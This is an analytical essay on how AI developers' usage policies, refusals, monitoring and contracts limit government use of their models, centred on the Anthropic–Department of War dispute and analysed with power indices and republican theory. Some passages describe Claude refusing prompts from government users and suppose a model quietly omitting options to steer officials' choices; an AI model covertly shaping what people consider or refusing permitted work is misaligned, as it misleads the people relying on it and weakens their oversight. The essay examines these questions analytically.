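# The power of AI developers to restrict how governments use their models

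## Usage policies and the dispute over limits on governments

Companies that develop large AI models sell access to governments, businesses and individuals, subject to conditions. The main conditions are in the developer's usage policy, which sets out the prohibited uses of its models. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which covers its Claude models, applies to everyone who enters anything into one of its products, including people who use Claude through a cloud provider or another firm's software. A state customer, meaning a government body that uses a company's product directly or through a contractor, gets the same terms as everyone else unless it negotiates different ones.

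Those terms would rule out much of what armies and police forces do. Anthropic forbids using its models to design weapons, build software for targeting or fire control, track people without their consent, or pick out material for a government to censor. The company therefore reserves the right to write separate terms for "certain governmental customers", fitted to their mission and legal powers, if it judges the remaining restrictions and safeguards adequate. It did this for the US Department of War, as the Trump administration has called the Department of Defense since September 2025. By January 2026 the Department's terms allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The terms continued to prohibit mass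 surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets with no human involved. The dispute that became public in February 2026 was over these two prohibitions.

### Three ways to limit a customer

A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, monitor the model while it runs and block uses the developer objects to, or write limits into a contract and rely on the customer to follow them. Anthropic does all three with the ordinary commercial Claude. Once a model runs on a government's or contractor's systems, the three methods no longer work together, and each has to be judged separately.

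Refusals trained into a model work without anyone at the company watching, and they remain when the model is moved to a secret network. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a federal appeals court ruling in the Department's favour, noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The District Court described an instance from 2025, when Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the general commercial model. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and the court found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result.

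Training is also a blunt way to enforce a policy about purposes, because a model responds to the wording of a request, and a request to sort phone records by location could serve a lawful foreign intelligence inquiry or a domestic dragnet. Anthropic also cannot adjust the refusals later, because it cannot access, alter or shut down a Claude model after delivery to the Department. To change them, it has to train a replacement, which the Department and outside cloud providers test before approving. Government lawyers worried that Anthropic might quietly change a model's behaviour before handing it over. They also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. That concession helps Anthropic, but it also means that government buyers take some of a model's training on trust whichever developer they choose.

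It is harder to establish how much of Claude's ordinary training applies to the military versions. Anthropic trains Claude on what it calls a constitution, a document of principles for the model's conduct. The D.C. Circuit counted this training among the company's restrictions. But *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) reports that the constitution does not govern the models Anthropic supplies to the Department, and that it played no part in the February confrontation.

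Monitoring and blocking depend on whose computers run the model. In its commercial products, Anthropic can stop an output in real time, and its staff can warn, slow down, suspend or cut off a customer they suspect of breaking the policy. Anthropic can do very little of this on Claude Gov, the version for national security users that the Department has accessed through partner companies' platforms since March 2025. A monitor there gives prompts a risk score, but it cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

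OpenAI kept more of this layer when it signed its own agreement with the Department. In *Our agreement with the Department of War*, OpenAI explains that its models run only in the cloud, with its own safety systems around them and security-cleared OpenAI staff in the loop. It does not put them on "edge" devices, meaning hardware in the field, where they might end up steering a weapon. OpenAI also runs and updates classifiers, programs that sort a model's traffic and flag forbidden uses, so it can check for itself whether the Department has broken the agreement's limits. For this reason, the company considers its limits more enforceable than Anthropic's. That seems right as far as enforcement goes, provided the arrangement works as described. Brianna Rosen pointed out in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, soon after the signing, that the contract was not public.

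The District Court called Anthropic's two prohibitions "a purely contractual limit". The company had no technical means of enforcing them, and it could not read the Department's prompts or directly see how it used Claude. The partner companies running the platforms, rather than the Department, agreed to the policy.

A contract can forbid a purpose, such as mass surveillance, that no technical filter could reliably recognise from a single prompt. But it only works if the government keeps to it or someone can enforce it, and the Harvard law student David Gantt (2026) doubts in *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* that anyone could. He argues that Anthropic almost certainly cannot monitor some classified settings, and that federal judges would be very reluctant to stop a sitting president from using AI in a military operation. The limit may then depend on the government's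 good faith, which Anthropic does not trust.

A developer that cannot police a contract can still decline to supply the next model, and Gantt may be underrating that leverage. It matters to a customer that wants to stay current, as the Department of War does. In the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* he issued in January, Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to arrange for new models to reach the troops within 30 days of public release (Department of War, 2026).

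### The all-lawful-uses clause

The February dispute grew out of a demand in the same strategy memorandum. Hegseth wanted models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and he gave officials 180 days to put standard "any lawful use" language into all of the Department's contracts for AI services. Such a term, called an all-lawful-uses clause, removes the supplier's own list of forbidden uses and leaves the law as the only formal limit on how the government uses a model.

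A supplier that agrees to all lawful uses gives up more when the law sets fewer limits. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), objected that the law sets too few. The US government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and for the whole population. Amodei argued that if this is legal today, it is only because the law has not caught up with AI. The main American rule on autonomous weapons, a Pentagon directive that requires rigorous testing before deployment, is internal policy and not a statute, as Rosen notes. The Department can therefore rewrite it, and in June the president ordered it to issue an update within 90 days, in the White House's *National Security Presidential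 Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). So on some questions, a government customer with an all-lawful-uses clause can itself change what the contract allows.

Supporters of the clause can reply that this is appropriate because voters can eventually remove the people who make laws and directives. If the rules on surveillance are too weak, they can argue, the remedy is to change them for every agency and supplier. In the same memorandum, the president made commanders and agency heads answerable for keeping AI use within the Constitution and the privacy laws, while a supplier's list has no such chain of responsibility.

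An all-lawful-uses clause can also affect more than the contract layer. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which does much of the federal government's buying, published a draft for civilian contracts, *Proposed Government AI System Terms and Conditions*. It would have given the government a licence for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the AI system from refusing a request on the basis of the supplier's discretionary policies. The ban on refusals would have limited how suppliers could train their models and block requests. The June revision dropped both provisions, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*.

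For national security systems, by contrast, the White House memorandum of June directs agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which personnel depend, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. It also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) interprets this as an order to drop AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. Agencies may well apply it that way, though the wording is mostly about what companies are able to do. Read literally, it applies more clearly to a safety system that the supplier runs and updates on its own servers than to a written prohibition that the supplier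 has no means to enforce.

### The accusation and the reply

Hegseth told Anthropic in person on 24 February 2026 that the Department had many other vendors, who "would never hold any veto power over" it, according to the undisputed account of Sarah Heck, the company's head of policy. Three days later, after Anthropic had refused to drop its two prohibitions, he wrote on X that the company's true objective was "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". In the same post he ordered a supply chain risk designation, a finding that bars a supplier from certain government systems on security grounds. President Trump had already accused the company that afternoon of trying to make the Department obey "their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution".

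Gantt makes a related complaint from nearly the opposite political position. He agrees with both of Anthropic's limits and describes the designation as "a brazen abuse of power". But he objects to what he calls "reverse regulation", in which private firms dictate how public institutions may use a critical technology. He argues that when Anthropic attaches such conditions to defence contracts, an unelected company makes a policy choice that Congress might otherwise make.

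Amodei denied that Anthropic wanted any such power. The day before the designation, he wrote that "the Department of War, not private companies, makes military decisions", and that the company had never objected to a particular operation. He said the Department was free to choose other contractors, and he offered to help it switch. A week later, in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the two exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas" and that operational decision-making was the military's role.

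The disagreement is partly about whether ruling out a whole category of use in advance gives the company a say in operations. Ordinarily it doesn't seem to, because a general who knows from the start that a tool is unavailable for some purpose plans without it, and nobody at the company hears about the plan. That would change if officers had to ask permission during a mission. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Department, declared in court that Anthropic's leaders had proposed something close to this in December 2025, saying that the Department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a prohibition. The District Court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on the operational chain beyond the usage policy itself. Still, people can disagree about what a category covers. The D.C. Circuit gave weight to a dispute over whether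 the prohibitions covered a particular operation abroad, which it thought had left the Department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

Amodei's distinction answers Hegseth better than it answers Gantt. If the limits are general rules about how the military may use a technology, they are not operational decisions. But Gantt thinks setting such rules is Congress's job.

### Wise, legal and legitimate limits

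People in this dispute often treat three separate questions as one: whether a limit is wise, whether it is legal, and whether the company is entitled to set it.

Whether Anthropic's limits are wise depends on facts about the technology and on how much one fears surveillance. Amodei argued against fully autonomous weapons mostly because he thought current models were not reliable enough to run them, though he thought such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. The two sides disagreed less here than their public language suggests. In Heck's account, Hegseth himself called the company's concerns "understandable".

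There is little dispute that the limits are legal. Gantt accepts that sellers may attach such restrictions and often do, and the Department may buy from someone else. The courts have disagreed about how much further the government may go against a supplier that refuses its terms. The California court found the measures against Anthropic unlawful, while the D.C. Circuit upheld an exclusion under a different statute. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic has asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider. Because these rulings address what the government may do to a supplier, they don't settle whether it was proper for the supplier to set the limit.

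*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) treats the dispute over developer vetoes on government use as a question of whether a private company has the authority to withhold its service from the state for uses that the state has determined to be lawful.

Suppose a town council is deciding whether buses may use the main street. This is a public decision, meaning one that belongs to a legislature, a court or officials answerable to the public. Even if the council chooses badly, its choice is legitimate because it had the right to decide, and residents who dislike the result have reason to put up with it until they can vote the councillors out. Now suppose the paving company refuses to lay a surface strong enough for buses because its owner thinks buses endanger children. The owner may be right, and pavers break no law by turning down work. Residents can grant both points and still ask why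 a paver should decide whether buses run. The owner can reasonably reply that the firm is not stopping any buses and that the council can hire someone else.

The answer is stronger if there are other pavers nearby. It is also stronger if the council never considered the question of buses, so that the owner overrode nobody. Rosen thinks something like this happened with military AI. Public institutions had not set clear limits, and companies tried to supply them through usage policies, which she considers no substitute for proper rules.

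## Veto power and agenda power

An AI developer that refuses to allow a government use prevents that use only if no other supplier will allow it. Game theorists and political scientists have ways to measure how much power such a refusal gives. They developed these methods mostly for votes in legislatures and councils, but the methods apply fairly well to government purchases. A developer can also have power without blocking anything, by deciding what to offer, and analyzing that power requires a different theoretical model.

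### When a refusal is a veto

*Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis 1995) defines a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is needed to change policy. Some veto players, such as presidents and legislative chambers, get this position from a constitution, while others, such as the parties in a coalition government, get it from their country's politics. No constitution gives an AI developer this position, so a developer can veto an outcome that others want only if the state cannot act without its product.

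Suppose a state wants to do something that requires an AI model, and k companies sell models that would work equally well. The action goes ahead if the state and at least one company agree. How much power does the state have, and how much does each company have?

Shapley and Shubik's *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954) offers one way to measure power. In its model, players join a group one at a time, in random order. The pivotal player is the one whose arrival turns a group that cannot act into one that can. A player's score is the share of all possible orders in which it is pivotal.

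There are k + 1 players, the state and k suppliers. The state is pivotal unless it joins first, because it needs at least one supplier to have joined before it. It joins first in 1/(k + 1) of the orders, so its score is k/(k + 1). A supplier is pivotal only if the state has already joined and no other supplier has, so the state must join first and that supplier second. This happens in 1/(k + 1) × 1/k = 1/(k(k + 1)) of the orders, which is the supplier's score. With one supplier, the state and the supplier score 1/2 each. With four, the state scores 4/5 and each supplier 1/20.

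The sociologist James Coleman thought Shapley and Shubik's method was the wrong way to measure power over most decisions. *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices* (Leech, 2002) explains that he objected to treating power as a share of a prize that the winners divide, because most collective decisions lead instead to an action whose consequences nobody can bargain over. In a 1971 paper, Coleman proposed a measure of the power to prevent action. Of all the combinations of members that could carry out an action together, a member's power to prevent it is the share that would fail if that member withdrew.

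In the buying example, a combination works if it contains the state and at least one supplier, so with k suppliers, 2ᵏ − 1 combinations work. A given supplier's withdrawal ruins only the combination in which it is the sole supplier. Its power to prevent action is therefore 1/(2ᵏ − 1), which falls from 1 with a single supplier to 1/15 with four. The state's power to prevent action is always 1, because no combination works without it.

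| Number of suppliers | State (Shapley-Shubik) | Each supplier (Shapley-Shubik) | Each supplier's power to prevent action (Coleman) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 1/12 | 1/7 |
| 4 | 4/5 | 1/20 | 1/15 |

Coleman derived the same formula for a fire alarm that any one member of a group can set off. A member who thinks the alarm should stay silent can choose not to set it off, but has very little power to stop the others from doing so. A developer that objects to a government's plans is in much the same position when its competitors are willing to sell to that government.

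Shapley and Shubik's measure is better for asking how much a supplier could get out of the state in price and terms, and Coleman's for asking whether it could stop the state. But even a Shapley-Shubik score of 1/20 may overstate the power of a supplier that the state can replace. *Links Are Not Enough* (2026), which models countries bargaining over agreements, contrasts the Shapley value, the general method behind the Shapley-Shubik score, with another standard idea, the core. The core consists of the divisions of a prize that no group of players could improve on by making its own arrangement. In that model, the core gives everything to the indispensable countries, while the Shapley value also rewards countries that are sometimes pivotal but not indispensable. Likewise, when the state has two or more equal suppliers, the core gives the state everything, because any supplier that demanded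 a share would lose the sale to a rival.

So a refusal is a veto only where the state has no substitute. Even then, the supplier cannot make the state do anything. Coleman measured the power to initiate action separately, as the share of failing combinations that a member could make succeed by joining. With one supplier, three combinations fail (nobody, the state alone and the supplier alone), and the supplier can make one of them succeed by joining. Its power to initiate the action is therefore only 1/3, although its power to prevent it is complete. Leech describes a similar position for the United States in the International Monetary Fund, where the voting rules guarantee it a veto over some important decisions without making it a dictator.

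If the many other vendors that Hegseth mentioned could have done the same work as well and as soon, Anthropic had no veto in Tsebelis's sense. It is far from certain that they could have, and the simple model leaves out that uncertainty.

### What the count of suppliers leaves out

Suppliers' models differ in quality. Suppose the best model is worth 100 to the state for some task and the second best is worth 80. If the better supplier refuses, the state loses only 20. The Shapley value, which can handle graded payoffs, gives the better supplier about 23, compared with about 17 if the two models were equally good and 50 if it had no rival. A lead in quality therefore adds to a supplier's power gradually, but it adds much more when the task has a minimum standard that only that supplier's model meets. A model that makes an error in one case out of five might be fine for sorting correspondence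 but useless for identifying targets. If only one model were accurate enough for targeting, the state would have one supplier for that task, however many companies offered models.

k should also include only the suppliers that could be ready by the time the state needs them, because a substitute that will be ready next year is no help with an operation next week. If four companies sell suitable models but the government has cleared only one for its secret networks, that company has a complete veto this month. Its power to prevent action drops to 1/15 once the government clears the other three.

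Even when two developers have the same prohibitions and competitors, their power over a state also depends on how quickly each can cut off its access. The Department could in practice keep running a Claude model that Anthropic had already delivered while it looked for a replacement. A company that runs its model on its own servers could cut off a customer the same day.

The formulas also treat each supplier's choice as independent. If all four refuse together, they have the same complete veto that a single supplier would have. *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (Coleman, 1968) observes that coalitions within a body can raise or lower its power to act, depending on how restrictive their own rules are. Suppose the four developers agree that none of them will sell for a certain purpose unless all four consent. The action then needs the agreement of the state and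 all four developers, so each developer can block it alone. The suppliers' combined Shapley-Shubik score rises from 1/5 to 4/5, and the state's falls from 4/5 to 1/5. The whole group's power to act, which Coleman measured as the share of all possible combinations that can go ahead, falls from 15/32 to 1/32.

Developers can produce some of this effect without an agreement. If each of them separately writes the same prohibition into its usage policy, the state has no supplier for that purpose. A fifth developer with the same prohibition does not increase k. However, a single company can end this veto by dropping the prohibition.

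Coleman's method also treats every combination as equally likely. Leech stresses that this describes the position the rules give each member and doesn't predict how anyone will behave. The chance that one developer's refusal will stop a government depends on what the other three want, which the 1/15 figure doesn't reflect. It is close to zero if they are keen to sell and close to one if they share the objection.

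### Blocking an end and withholding a means

Governments mostly want models for tasks such as finding a suspect, translating intercepted messages or planning a supply route, and there is usually more than one way to do each. Similarly, the town in the paving example could send its buses down another street.

The model can account for other ways of reaching the same end. If the state's own analysts could reach it without outside help, every combination containing the state succeeds whether or not the developer joins. The developer's power to prevent the end is then zero, even if it is the only company in the world selling such an AI model. If the other routes depend on other outsiders, those outsiders count as extra suppliers. For example, if two firms sell older software that would also do the job, they and the sole AI developer each have a power of 1/7 to prevent the end. A developer can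 therefore withhold its AI model completely and still have little or no power to prevent the end.

A government may still reasonably complain about a supplier's refusal, because the other route could be slower, more expensive or more dangerous for its soldiers. But every seller who turns down work places some burden on the customer, and a refusal is a veto only if that burden is so great that the state gives up.

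The harder problem is deciding what the government's goal is. Amodei gives the example of personal records that the government can already buy. If the goal is to learn where one suspect went last month, an analyst can search the records by hand, and a developer that refuses to provide its model withholds only a convenience. If the goal is to learn where everybody went, there may never be enough analysts, and refusing comes close to blocking the policy. A company defending its refusal will tend to describe the goal narrowly, while a government objecting to it will tend to describe the goal broadly, and both descriptions can be accurate.

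### Take it or leave it

Developers often sell to a government with conditions rather than refusing outright. This gives them some agenda power, the ability to decide which options others can choose from and how to define them.

The standard model comes from *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978). The paper models local referendums in which an agency proposes a budget and residents vote yes or no. If they vote no, a fall-back budget fixed by law takes effect. Nobody else can put a proposal to the vote, so residents can't hold out for the budget that most of them would like best.

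Suppose a voter wants to spend 5 million dollars on schools and dislikes overspending and underspending equally. If the fall-back is zero, the voter will accept anything up to 10 million, because 10 is no further from 5 than zero is. If the fall-back is 3 million, the voter will accept nothing above 7 million. A lower fall-back therefore lets the agency get a higher budget. Romer and Rosenthal suggested testing this in Oregon, where the amount a school district could raise without a vote depended on a base figure from 1916. They predicted that, other things being equal, districts with a lower base would spend more.

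In the main model, the agency wants the largest budget it can get. A second version has a proposer that prefers a particular budget and proposes exactly that whenever the voters would accept it. A developer with a usage policy resembles this second proposer, except that it wants to allow less than the government wants.

A scale from 0 to 10 can represent the permitted uses of a model, where 0 means the state has no access. In this example, the state wants 10 and the developer wants 4. If nobody else sells a suitable model, the state is left with 0 if it rejects the developer's terms, so it willingly accepts 4. The developer gets what it wanted without anyone using a veto. If the developer had wanted 2, the state would have accepted that too.

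Now suppose a rival offers 9. The state's outside option, meaning what it can still do if it rejects the developer's terms, rises from 0 to 9, so it will turn down anything lower. If the developer insists on 4, the state gets 9 from the rival, and the developer loses the customer without changing what the state does.

A rival offering 3 would make no difference, because the state would still prefer 4. Competition reduces a developer's agenda power only if some competitor offers looser terms. Ten companies with nearly identical usage policies give the state about the same options as a single company would.

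*Veto Players* (Tsebelis 2002) argues that the smaller the set of outcomes that could replace the status quo, the less it matters who controls the agenda. In this example, a state with an outside option of 0 would accept nearly any point on the line, so the developer can choose where to settle. If the state's outside option is 9, the two sides can negotiate only over the points between 9 and 10.

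The state can also make take-it-or-leave-it offers, such as an all-lawful-uses clause that it refuses to negotiate. The government proposes 10, and the developer must accept that or lose the contract. Romer and Rosenthal assume that the law fixes the fall-back and the proposer cannot change it. But a government with sanctions available can make a supplier's fall-back worse. A developer that would rather lose one contract than accept 10 might accept 10 if the alternative were a supply chain risk designation, which could also drive away other customers. Similarly, a developer can threaten to withdraw its product from a state that already depends on it.

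The line from 0 to 10 also oversimplifies usage policies. A policy is a set of separate prohibitions, and a state may care a lot about one and hardly at all about the rest. Two rival suppliers could both seem to offer 9 while forbidding different things. A state that wants autonomous weapons gains nothing from a supplier that forbids them but allows surveillance.

### Options that never come up

The voters in Romer and Rosenthal's model know what they would have preferred. *Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) is about issues that never reach a vote. It defines "nondecision-making" as limiting decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. Its example comes from a study of a small town called Springdale, where the school administrators had serious grievances. The town's leaders were mostly not professionals, its values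 were rural, and by tradition it settled everything by unanimous vote. The administrators kept quiet because they could see that a complaint would fail.

To the objection that researchers cannot observe something that does not happen, Bachrach and Baratz replied that researchers can observe the grievance and the arrangements that keep it from being raised. Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, thought the concept was still confused because it did not separate covert control from a general bias in the system. This distinction matters for AI. A company that secretly trained its model to steer officials away from a subject would be exercising covert control. It would not be if the model had picked up that habit from its training text, although the officials might see the same shortened list of options.

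Steven Lukes, in *Power: A Radical View*, added a third dimension of power, in which power shapes what people want, so they go along with an arrangement that harms them and never form a grievance. The Springdale administrators, by contrast, knew what they wanted but did not ask for it. Dowding (2006), in *Three‐Dimensional Power*, argues that we should distinguish morally between those who knowingly hold this third kind of power and those who do not realise they have it.

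*Social Theory and the Problem of Power* (Social Theory Applied, 2013) describes a main criticism of Lukes, which is that he defines people's interests by their hypothetical desires. If power produces people's actual preferences, their real interests must be whatever they would want without it, which nobody can observe. Anyone who claims that contented people have mistaken their own interests has to say what those interests are, and may just be describing his or her own. This seems to me a serious problem for Lukes when he writes about whole societies.

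 It is less of a problem for a piece of software, because people can compare one model's answers with another's.

### Who defines "mass surveillance", and what developers train models to do

If a contract forbids "mass surveillance", someone still has to decide what the term covers. A narrow reading might cover only the bulk interception of private communications. A wider one would also cover the analysis of movement and browsing records that the government has bought lawfully. Switching from the wide reading to the narrow one could move the state from 4 to 7 on the line of permitted uses without any change to the contract's wording.

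In practice, whoever controls the system tends to set the definition. OpenAI creates a working definition when it decides what its classifiers flag. Officials using Claude Gov interpret the prohibition from day to day, and Anthropic can object only if it learns what they are doing. Under an all-lawful-uses clause, public bodies set the definition.

These arrangements also affect which disagreements come to light. If officials read a term narrowly on a secret network, the developer may never learn that there was anything to dispute. If a developer's classifier applies the term broadly, officials may stop proposing certain uses because they expect the system to block them, which would closely resemble the Springdale case.

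Training raises the same issue less visibly. Claude's refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were plain to see, and a visible refusal works like a term in an offer, since the customer knows about the limit and can look elsewhere. The customer would not know about the limit if a model answered the question but left something out. An officer who asks for ways to locate an armed group and gets five good suggestions has no reason to suspect that the model left out a sixth. If officials worked with one model for years and its answers gradually shaped which options they considered reasonable, that would be closer to Lukes's third dimension.

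The government lawyers' worry about quiet changes to a model applies to any developer, but it is not evidence that any developer has made such changes. Officials can look for evidence by giving the same request to models from several companies. If only one model leaves out an option, its training is a likely cause. If all the models leave it out, officials will not detect the omission unless they know about the option from another source.

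### Three questions for every case

Governments and companies both have reasons to be inconsistent about whether the state could get the same capabilities elsewhere in time. A government may say that it has plenty of vendors when it is bargaining, but that a refusal endangers its operations when it is justifying a penalty. A company may tell a customer that it is free to leave while advertising its product as one that nobody else can match. The state's actions after the refusal, and how long they took, are better evidence than either side's claims.

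*Could the state reach the same end by other means?* The answer depends on how broadly one describes the end, so it helps to use a description the state gave before the dispute began. It also matters whether the state could use the other means alone or would need another outsider's agreement.

The supplier or the state may set the options and define the terms, or each may do so at a different stage. For example, one side may draft a prohibition that the other then interprets. A supplier with no veto may still have written the definition that everyone uses.

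## Domination and whether a state can suffer it

Suppose a developer can shut down a ministry's AI model whenever it likes but never does, and officials use the model as they please. They still have a reason to keep the developer happy, because their work depends on its goodwill. Political philosophers call this domination, which means being subject to another's power to interfere at will, whether or not the other uses it.

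The idea of domination belongs to republicanism, a tradition of political thought that goes back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to the American party. The historian Quentin Skinner and the philosopher Philip Pettit revived the tradition in the late twentieth century, and Pettit later extended the idea of domination from individuals to states.

### The kindly master

Pettit's standard example is a slave whose kind master leaves him alone year after year. The slave can still do as he wishes only while the master lets him, and republicans think this is enough to make him unfree. In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, Pettit quotes the seventeenth-century writer Algernon Sidney, who thought a man was a slave even if he served "the best and gentlest man in the world". In a 2024 interview with geopolitique.eu, *What Is Republicanism?*, Pettit contrasts the slave with the Roman citizen, whom the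 law protected in the choices central to a human life.

Domination differs from interference. In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), Pettit says that someone interferes with a choice by removing an option, penalizing it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. A developer could interfere with a state customer by cutting off a model, supplying one that quietly leaves out certain answers, or warning that it might do either. It dominates the customer if it has the power to interfere at will, even if it never uses that power. Pettit gives the example of an employer who could fire staff for speaking about the government but lets them speak freely at election time. The staff still speak with the employer's permission, even if nobody mentions it.

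Interference can also occur without domination. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, describes a drinker who gives a friend the key to the alcohol cabinet and makes the friend promise to wait 24 hours before returning it whenever the drinker asks for it. The friend restricts the drinker's choices, but on the drinker's own terms. A government that asks a developer to block certain requests from its staff is in the same position, provided it can also have the block removed.

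Critics object that, on this account, domination is everywhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) describes a gentle giant who could overpower his neighbours but never would, and Ian Shapiro's playground bully, who could beat up any smaller child but is known to attack only black children. It seems odd to say that the bully dominates the white children just as much. Similarly, if a developer is known to cut off only surveillance work, a health ministry has much less to fear than an intelligence agency, even if the developer could cut off both.

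Pettit can accept much of this. He agrees that people have more reason to worry when interference is more likely, and he thinks domination is clearly objectionable only when it threatens basic liberties, such as speaking, associating and moving house. But he insists that someone else's power over you is a separate reason for concern, however unlikely they are to use it.

### When is power arbitrary?

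The political theorist Frank Lovett, who has written with Pettit, originally set three conditions for domination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes them as dependence, an imbalance of power, and arbitrariness.

Someone depends on a relationship if it would be hard to leave. An employee who could easily find an equally good job depends very little on the boss. How hard it is for a state customer to leave depends mostly on its best alternative, and leaving can become harder after the contract is signed. A ministry that has rebuilt its procedures around one model is more dependent than when it signed, even though the contract hasn't changed.

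Lovett later dropped the requirement of an imbalance of power. Andreas Schmidt had persuaded him with the example of two equally fast gunslingers, each of whom can kill the other at will. Governments and AI developers can be in a similar position. A government may be able to ruin a developer with a supply chain risk designation, while the developer may be able to interrupt a military operation. On Lovett's later view, the two could dominate each other.

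The third condition causes the most disagreement. Lovett held that power is arbitrary unless effective rules, procedures or goals, known to everyone concerned, reliably constrain it. He imagined a ruling group that agrees to write down its privileges and let independent judges enforce them. The privileges are still unfair, but Lovett thought this reduced domination because the rulers can no longer act on a whim. He allowed that if officials had strictly followed explicit rules, apartheid might have stopped being domination, though it would still have been oppression.

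Pettit thinks the people subject to a power must share control over it. On his view, the subordinate groups in Lovett's example are still dominated, because they have no say in the rules. Samuel Arnold and John Harris prefer a third test, which they find in Pettit's early work: power is not arbitrary if it serves the public's interests. But people disagree about what those interests are, so many will experience such power as somebody else's will.

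The same usage policy can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose a developer publishes its prohibitions, applies them equally to all customers, and can rewrite them with a month's notice. The policy passes the interests test if the prohibitions are good for the public. It passes Lovett's test if something reliably holds the company to the published text, and Pettit's test only if the customers or the public have some control over the policy.

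The interests test is the least useful for this dispute, because it implies that a company is entitled to set any limit that is wise. Lovett's test is better, but a company could pass it while writing all the rules itself. A definition close to Pettit's therefore fits best. Power is arbitrary when neither those subject to it nor rules they control effectively check it, even if the company has excellent reasons for its decisions.

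### Can anyone dominate a state?

Republican theorists call domination by the state *imperium* and domination by private parties *dominium*. In Pettit's theory, as Simpson summarises it, the state protects people from dominium by enforcing the criminal law and pursuing social justice. The people protect themselves from imperium by voting, protesting, disobeying and, as a last resort, rebelling. This arrangement doesn't clearly cover a developer that can switch off a government's tools, because the developer is a private party with power over the state, which is supposed to restrain private parties.

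Pettit wrote in 1997 that only individuals could suffer domination, though often as members of a group. *The Domination of States* (Gädeke, 2016) explains that he later extended the theory, arguing in "A Republican Law of Peoples" (2010) and related work that states should also be free from domination by other states, international organisations and powerful private agents, including transnational corporations. Pettit's *The globalized republican ideal* (2016) also lists multinational corporations among the possible dominators. His view is close to Skinner's idea of a free state, which Enroth quotes in *On the Uses of Republican Theory*. Such a state can act on the general will of its citizens because it depends on nobody else's will.

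A government's remedies against a developer depend heavily on where the company is based. If a developer dominates its own government, the legislature can usually pass a law limiting what the company may do. A government that buys from a foreign developer may have no such remedy. Hamilton (2025) argues in *Digital Domination* that social media and advertising companies escape accountability because they operate across borders and innovate faster than regulators can respond. A domestic legislature may also act too slowly, since a company can switch off a model in minutes and passing a law may take months.

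### Why the citizens matter

Pettit is willing to assume that dominating a group matters only because of its effects on the individuals in it. Cécile Laborde and Miriam Ronzoni make a similar claim in their work on what makes a state free. A ministry has no life of its own that domination could make worse. So if a state's dependence on a company is objectionable, it must wrong the citizens in some way.

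According to Gädeke, people can make some choices only together, such as whether to introduce free health care. If an outsider can overrule such a choice, the citizens lose some control over what they do as a group. They may also become afraid to plan, or start choosing whatever they expect the outsider to accept. All this can happen even if nobody interferes with any of them individually. If a parliament votes to use AI to detect tax fraud and a developer can stop the programme, most people's private lives may go on as before, but their votes count for less.

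This argument assumes that the state acts for its citizens. Pettit therefore thinks that a state has a claim against outside domination only if it is representative, meaning that its people effectively control it or that it at least does not oppress them. He thinks it would be "madness" to give an oppressive state the same protection. If a developer refuses to help a dictator's secret police track dissidents, the dissidents do not seem to lose any control over their government, because they had none.

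Gädeke thinks Pettit's exception is too broad. She imagines a small dictatorship under the power of a much stronger neighbour. Rebels overthrow the dictator and set up a free government, but it can carry out its plans only if the neighbour is pleased or indifferent. The neighbour therefore always had power over the people, because it limited their ability to form a government of their own. Similarly, an AI company that can shut down a dictator's computer systems will probably be able to shut down those of the elected government that replaces him.

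Pettit and Gädeke could probably agree about many cases in which a company refuses to sell. Gädeke objects to lasting power over a state, and a company that never supplied a dictator has no system it can shut off under his successor. She and Pettit would disagree more about a company that sells to a dictator but keeps control of the system.

Citizens of a democracy don't control everything their government does. A secret surveillance programme that the legislature has never heard of isn't a collective choice in the way that a public vote on health care is. A company that blocks such a programme may frustrate some officials without taking anything from the voters. The claim that a company has overridden the public is therefore stronger when the legislature has openly authorised the particular use.

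### The limit as a protection for citizens

If a government has too much power over its own people, a developer's limit might protect citizens' freedom rather than threaten it. Amodei's argument about surveillance can be put in republican terms. If officials may legally assemble a detailed picture of anyone's life, people have reason to fear those officials even if they never do it. A developer that withholds the technology takes away some of that power.

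Pettit describes the long-standing republican ideal of a mixed constitution, in which several authorities check one another. Such a constitution also exposes every authority to the people's power to elect and contest. A developer that can refuse the government might resemble one of these authorities, but citizens generally can't vote out its chief executive.

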